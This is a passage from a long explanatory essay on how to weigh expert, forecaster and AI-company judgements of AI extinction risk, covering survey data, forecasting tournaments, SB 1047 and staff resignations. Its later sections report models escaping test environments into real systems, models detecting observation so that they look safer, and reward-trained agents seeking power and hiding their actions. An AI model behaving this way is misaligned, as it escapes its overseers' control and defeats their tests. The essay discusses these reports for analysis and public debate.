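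Researchers' opinions about the pace of AI are also hard to compare over time. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% wanted it slower, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted it faster. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers seem to have become much more cautious since 2023, while the systems became far more capable. Some of the difference may come from the question, though, because a person can support slowing the few most advanced projects while wanting AI in general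 to progress quickly.

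## Forecasters against domain experts: who predicted better

The AI researchers who gave disaster a one in twenty chance knew a great deal about AI, but few had any record as forecasters. Superforecasters had strong forecasting records but usually little expertise in AI. In 2022, people from both groups answered the same questions about AI, and enough time has passed to check some of their answers.

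### The case for asking forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasts because of a problem much like Goldman's. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next, and he wondered what "expert" could then mean. He went on to collect and score predictions. In later tournaments a small share of the volunteers kept beating the rest, and Tetlock called them superforecasters.

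In 2023, Scott Alexander, the blogger who had compiled the 2015 list of worried researchers, wrote in *Through a Glass Darkly* that most AI experts seemed unprepared for hard questions about the future. He asked what would happen if somebody put such questions to experts on prediction instead. He argued that superforecasters often know less about a subject but make up for it by avoiding common errors of judgement. They also have a track record that anyone can inspect, and few of them had built a career on developing AI or warning about it.

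Their record, however, comes mostly from questions about politics and economics that resolve within about two years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) admitted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones are hard to find.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

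Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to design a better test of forecasters against domain experts. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were domain experts. Secondary accounts sometimes swap these two numbers, and so does a summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. But that summary's own table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there were more than 80.

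*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the format. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. After a round of discussion, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone argued again and gave new forecasts.

For questions about dates up to 2030, the organisers could wait and reward whoever turned out to be right. For later dates they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those whose predictions were closest scored highest. The organisers also offered prizes for well-argued explanations.

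Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict other people's forecasts, so it indicates accuracy only if those forecasts are accurate. Those who scored well tended to give lower estimates of AI risk, and Hadshar suggests that this might be a reason to trust the lower estimates. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting what other superforecasters would say. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may already have known each other's views.

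The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates for AI as the cause:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
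| Extinction, AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The two groups differed more on AI, in percentage points, than on any other danger in the tournament, and they came closest to agreeing on nuclear war.

The strict definition of extinction, a human population below 5,000, may explain part of the gap. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. These are good arguments that some people would survive, but they do not show that people would stay in control. Carlsmith's argument and the direct extinction questions in the AI Impacts surveys also include disasters in which humanity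 survives without power, while the superforecasters' 0.38% excludes them.

The superforecasters' low figure also depended partly on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone took the later survey.) For a reader who is now almost sure that AGI will arrive by 2070, 1% is therefore the more relevant superforecaster estimate.

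The disagreement made little difference to priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when they had to divide $50 billion and imagine that nobody was yet spending anything on any of the dangers.

### Why nobody changed their mind

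Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. This is odd if each side respected the other, because the disagreement itself gave both a reason to reconsider. The 30 specialists saw a much greater danger than the 88 superforecasters, who had excellent records and saw hardly any.

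Several participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One doubted they had ever had a conversation that changed anybody's mind in a comment thread where people reply days apart, and had kept wanting to set up calls instead. Another waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the reasoning by the time they came. That person's team had about a dozen members, most with anonymous usernames, and many of their notes looked hasty.

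Participants also complained about one another's knowledge. One saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI, and another thought the most worried people understood machine learning only superficially. Someone else recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Only a few people chose to write about their experience, and other teams may have done better, but their accounts are a reason not to treat the final numbers as the result of a thorough debate.

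About half the experts (51%) dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that taking part was a stranger decision for experts than for superforecasters, who enter tournaments as a hobby, and that it may have attracted experts who were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the world's most important problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median may therefore reflect the views of that community more than those of AI specialists in general.

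Both medians may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. When they put extinction questions to members of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had opinions. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

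The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. This time the two sides worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers should change their minds the most.

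### What happened to the short-range forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports how forecasters and domain experts did on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than either group had predicted on three standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. In July 2025 AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

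| What happened | Probability experts had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Neither group thought any of these results more likely than not, but the experts came closer each time. If the four results were independent pieces of evidence, we could multiply the ratios to find out how strongly they favour the experts' view of AI progress:

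$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

Someone who had thought forecasters and domain experts equally likely to have the better view would now be more than 98% sure that the experts had it.

That is far too confident, because all four results have much the same cause. Language models improved faster than people expected, and a model that is better at mathematics and reasoning will do better on most such tests. A superforecaster who had learned in 2023 that models were far ahead of expectations on MATH would surely have raised the other three estimates. In the extreme case, where the four results amount to a single surprise, they count as only one typical ratio, about 2.8, which would make our reader 74% sure. The right answer is between 74% and 98%, probably closer to the lower end.

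Both groups expected too much progress on green technology, and the experts were further off, so the experts did not have better judgement about technology in general. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would explain why they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about carbon capture.

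Forecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than choosing the better group would have.

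The institute had hoped to learn whether good short-range forecasters saw more or less existential risk than bad ones. All the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were close to zero. One likely reason is that the people most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future, so the outcomes could not show which group was right about 2100.

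More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Researchers' forecasts since 2016

AI researchers also made checkable predictions in the AI Impacts surveys about when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded the 2016 answers in 2023 and was at first astonished by their accuracy. Of the milestones he could count as early or late, six came sooner than the median forecast and six came later. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good history essay for a high school class in 2023, and it did. The only milestone outside their 90% range was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI still had not done.

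The 2022 answers contradicted this impression. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but Alexander judged that a program had reached that level in 2019.

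Alexander suspected that the researchers had been lucky in 2016. People with no clear idea when something will happen may pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard problem, and give the same number whenever anyone asks. Such a guess can be right by chance, but it will be wrong if someone repeats it just before the event. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if respondents had kept giving the same number of years.

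The 2016 forecasts look worse now than they did in 2023, because AI has since reached some of the hardest milestones. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

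Neither a credential in AI nor a good track record helped much here. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score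 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Company leaders made the closest predictions, although a novice applying Goldman's test of interests would have discounted them first, since they profit when investors expect fast progress. They knew what their unreleased models could do and how much money they were about to spend, and this knowledge seems to have outweighed their bias. It was mostly knowledge about the near future of their own products, so it lends less support to what they say about extinction.

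Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to compare, and he had a reputation for optimism to defend. He also acknowledges that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth so far.

The research group Epoch AI examined predictions about 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter on AI. Many were junior AI professionals. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. They forecast the benchmarks well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its official rating of the danger that its models would help someone make biological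 or similar weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

These forecasters were far more alarmed about AI than the superforecasters of 2022, and their success suggests that alarmed people can still make sober predictions about it. But within the group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. As in the tournament, accuracy over a year was very little evidence of who was right about the long run.

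AI may also be unusually hard for everyone to forecast. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website that gives more weight to users who have been right before. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical formula by 0.88 points on AI questions, compared with 1.25 points on questions of all kinds. The AI questions may just have been harder, but the result agrees with the other evidence.

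### Timelines in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026 it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system on the market that beats 90% of human professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

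In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts, but the order has since reversed. Their more recent forecasts also had AI completing software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecasts did. Over the nine months before those forecasts, the superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They changed their minds readily when the evidence changed, as people with good forecasting records are expected to do.

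Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. When the survey began, AI could manage software tasks of about an hour and a half at that level of reliability, and the experts and superforecasters expected this to rise to about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

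Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect far more. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said in November that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers some time in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* and has since calculated that events are moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd counts the scenario among the best forecasts he examined, though the group was grading its own work. The group's milestone is narrower than the institute's, since an AI that replaces AI researchers might take years to replace lawyers and accountants. Even so, it is hard to believe both groups. Forecasters' record since 2022 is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because a group that underestimated progress for four years could now overcorrect.

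### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026, readers could also get forecasts from AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about topics such as prices, conflicts and elections. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the human forecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the estimates of several language models.

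The human forecasts in this comparison dated from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the machines were being compared with forecasts people had made two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to resist the claim, but the objection is fair, and the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats.

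*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to be meaningful. About a year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, withdrew that judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He had meanwhile been working with a company that makes AI forecasters.

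Forecasters' success with elections and share prices does not seem to carry over to AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, months before OpenAI published its solution.

### What 241 language models answered

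In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put one of the AI Impacts extinction questions, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time.

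This looks like an impressive consensus, but agreement is only as good as the independence behind it. Suppose that the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $n$ models carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Adding a thousand more models would not raise it above two.

Nobody has measured this correlation, but it is probably high. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes news about the researchers' surveys and very likely the survey question itself. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the companies' later training. The 10% figure could also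 easily have been in the training text, since it was the researchers' median answer in 2023 when AI Impacts asked about humans losing control of AI.

The models Kauk tested were also general-purpose and had no web access, unlike the specialised systems that match superforecasters. Longer reasoning hardly changed their estimates, though one might expect it to change them at least a little if the models had been working out the answer for themselves.

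Imitation less easily explains why more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. The more expensive models may have been better at assessing the danger, or their estimates may have reflected more of what safety researchers have written about it. Newer models were also generally more capable than older ones but did not give higher estimates, which counts against the first explanation.

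Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data, which would show whether the models had copied those figures. The training data would still include the arguments that led people to the figures, from Bostrom's book to LeCun's replies, so the models' estimates would not be fully independent of the human ones.

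## 2023 to 2026: governments choose advisers, and company insiders speak out

Governments had to choose advisers on AI long before anyone could check whether the forecasts were right. They mostly chose company executives and famous computer scientists. From 2024, employees of the AI companies also spoke out. Unlike most professors, they could claim to have seen the systems before release.

### Two Senate hearings

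On 16 May 2023, two weeks after newspapers reported Hinton's resignation, a US Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI. They were Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology known for criticising deep learning.

Altman asked Congress to regulate his own industry. He wanted an agency to license the most capable models, tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and outside audits. Montgomery preferred rules for risky uses of AI. Marcus supported an agency but wanted independent scientists to check the companies' work.

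The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman, who had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman's answer was about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman replied that he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the statement that mentioned it.

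Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job. Running OpenAI was enough for Kennedy to consider Altman a possible regulator, although the Center for AI Safety later left him off its list of AI scientists.

The same subcommittee heard three researchers on 25 July: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the most specific warning. After six months of work with biosecurity specialists, he thought that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. OpenAI has since raised its rating of this danger, which partly supports him, though a company's rating is weaker evidence than an independent trial. Russell asked for a rule requiring developers to switch off any system that breaks into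 other computers or copies itself.

Neither hearing had a witness who specialized in studying bias or surveillance. But that September, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had repeated the test of face-analysis programs, attended a closed Senate forum with trade union leaders, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates.

### Who went to Bletchley

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The guests came from the leading AI companies, universities, and several small groups that worked on the danger of losing control of AI. The organisers included a sceptic, Yann LeCun, as well as Bengio and Russell. Musk also attended, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed him on stage in London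 afterwards.

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affected most. Some groups that studied those effects, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, had been invited. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a point similar to the letter's in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

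In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed that spring's warnings of a "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of academic papers on the danger.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain announced at Bletchley that Bengio would chair an international review of the evidence. About 30 countries, and the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, each nominated a member of the review's advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the researchers who write the text decide what goes into it. Governments have more power over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

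Bengio's advisers included people who disagreed with him. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, listed Hinton and Russell as senior advisers. It also listed Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take the AI Impacts survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who distrusts estimates of the probability of extinction.

Where experts disagree, the writers describe the range of opinion rather than taking a vote or averaging estimates. On loss of control, the 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but it does not tell a layperson how many experts hold each view or which group has the better reasons. An interim edition in 2024 also had a section for differing views, where the Irish panel member worried that its language could make humanity's outlook seem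 bleak whatever anyone did.

The 2026 edition, published in February, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control, but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It added that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes tests less reliable. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. These incidents show how quickly a cautious summary of the evidence can go out of date, although they did not amount to the permanent loss of control that the experts had described.

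Bengio also advised the British government's AI taskforce from 2023. Bareis and colleagues note that from late 2024 he chaired a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. Because he advised British, European and international bodies, a novice should remember Goldman's point about independence when all three describe the danger in similar terms.

### SB 1047: the experts split over a law

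In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate the number of operations as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of connection strengths in the network and $D$ the number of tokens it learns from. A network with a trillion connections would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens. As far as outsiders knew, no model had done so when the legislators voted.

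The developer of such a model would have had to:

- publish a safety plan, and be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours;
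- refrain from punishing employees who reported dangers.

The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules.

| Expert | Position | Known for | Relevant interests in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | For | Neural networks | Had left Google the year before |
| Yoshua Bengio | For | Neural networks | Chaired the international review |
| Stuart Russell | For | AI textbook, research on controlling AI | Ran a university centre for AI safety |
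| Yann LeCun | Against | Neural networks | Chief AI scientist at Meta, which opposed the bill |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Image recognition | Stanford professor with a new AI company |
| Andrew Ng | Against | Machine learning and teaching it | Ran a fund that started AI companies |

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They argued that the next generation of models might pose severe risks, and that the bill mostly required companies to keep promises they had already made.

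Ng objected that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated uses. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he argued, and nobody expects its maker to guarantee that it will never do harm. Li feared that developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download and modify, because they might be liable for what strangers did with them. She also feared that universities would suffer most. The final bill partly addressed her concern by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. But they remained responsible for versions that other people had modified cheaply. LeCun said the effort rested on an illusion of existential risk.

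The six computer scientists were well qualified to judge whether future models might help someone build a weapon, though biologists and security specialists were at least as qualified. The computer scientists knew much less about whether a duty of reasonable care would drive companies out of California, a question of law and economics. Li and Ng knew how academics and small companies use freely available models, so their warnings about research deserved more weight than their predictions about the state's economy.

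Opponents of the bill had more obvious commercial interests, but supporters had interests too. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety, and he gave up his stake after critics pointed this out. Politicians could choose whichever expert suited them. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li when she opposed the bill, which Musk supported.

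Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and he wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI could do. He still wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

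Newsom's point about model size soon looked reasonable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones on several tests, although training it had taken only about a thirtieth of the computing in the bill's threshold. But this was a reason to cover more models rather than to veto the bill. Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to advise him on a replacement, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

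### A Nobel Prize in Physics

On 8 October 2024, nine days after the veto, Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries behind machine learning with neural networks. In a call during the announcement, Hinton again said he worried about these systems "getting out of control".

The prize committee had honoured Hinton's work from the 1980s, which used ideas from statistical physics to make neural networks learn. Some physicists complained that this was computer science. Like the Turing Award, the prize did not show that he could predict how AI would affect people. But far more people have heard of the Nobel Prize, and supporters of regulation could now call him a Nobel laureate. Frank Wilczek's physics Nobel had added prestige to the 2014 article he signed with Stephen Hawking, even though Wilczek did not work on AI. Hinton did, so opponents could not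 dismiss his warnings as coming from outside the field.

Campaigners still list such honours. Introducing a statement that criticised Anthropic, *AISN #86*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, said the more than 1,000 signatories included Nobel laureates, Turing Award winners and winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### What employees could know

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have private evidence about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are, but little obligation to share it. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower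 laws protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried these employees was legal.

They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after those channels failed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

The complaint about confidentiality was well founded. Weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had refused, and said this put about 85% of his family's wealth at risk. OpenAI dropped the condition after the Vox report.

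Kokotajlo also made a claim that others could check. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. In the same interview, he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. He knew about the India test from his job but could not have the same kind of knowledge about the future, so readers had no reason to trust both statements equally.

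Insiders' access to AI systems is also limited as evidence because AI companies do not hire at random. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic largely out of concern about safety, and it has attracted people who share that concern. If most of its researchers are worried, they may have seen something alarming, or they may have been worried when they applied. Company leaders have made good short-range forecasts, so insiders deserve particular attention on how fast the systems are improving, but not on the risk of extinction.

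In September 2024 the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman invited former company insiders to testify, including two people from OpenAI and Margaret Mitchell, the ethics researcher whom Google had fired in 2021. What Mitchell had seen at Google led her to worry about different things than the OpenAI witnesses did.

### September 2026: a resignation, and colleagues who agreed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction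 warning that split Silicon Valley* that the announcement passed 150 million views within two days.

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher who had resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence to its intended goals. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

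Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such statements, which differed more than the title suggests. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but that humanity would be lucky to avoid every bad outcome at the present pace. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, said Coxon's view was common among her peers.

These statements are good evidence that the fear was widespread and sincere. They cannot show how widespread it was, because employees who disagreed had little reason to reply to a former colleague's viral post. The people who did reply had worked together, read the same arguments and in several cases quoted one another, so they did not reach their views independently.

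Coxon's posts also contained little private evidence of the kind the 2024 letter had described. He reported what colleagues believed, and said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher with almost five years at OpenAI, makes an argument that others can examine. It argues that models increasingly detect when people are watching them, so experiments will soon reveal almost nothing about how they would behave unobserved, and a model could look safer without becoming safer. The researcher agrees with critics that language models still need far more data than people do and barely learn after training, but no longer thinks that this limits the danger much.

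### Christiano's estimates

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent to work on safety oversight. Almost no one had more relevant credentials. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing the technique of training language models on human feedback, and notes that he had led safety work at OpenAI and at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Chivers (2026), reporting Christiano's views for Semafor in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, identified him as an author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

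Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gave his reasons in two steps. First, companies may soon fully automate AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. The automated researchers would then build better ones. He thought the evidence on the strength of this feedback was very uncertain, but that six months of it might improve algorithms more than the previous decade had. Second, companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. He thought the incidents of that summer showed this was more than a theoretical worry.

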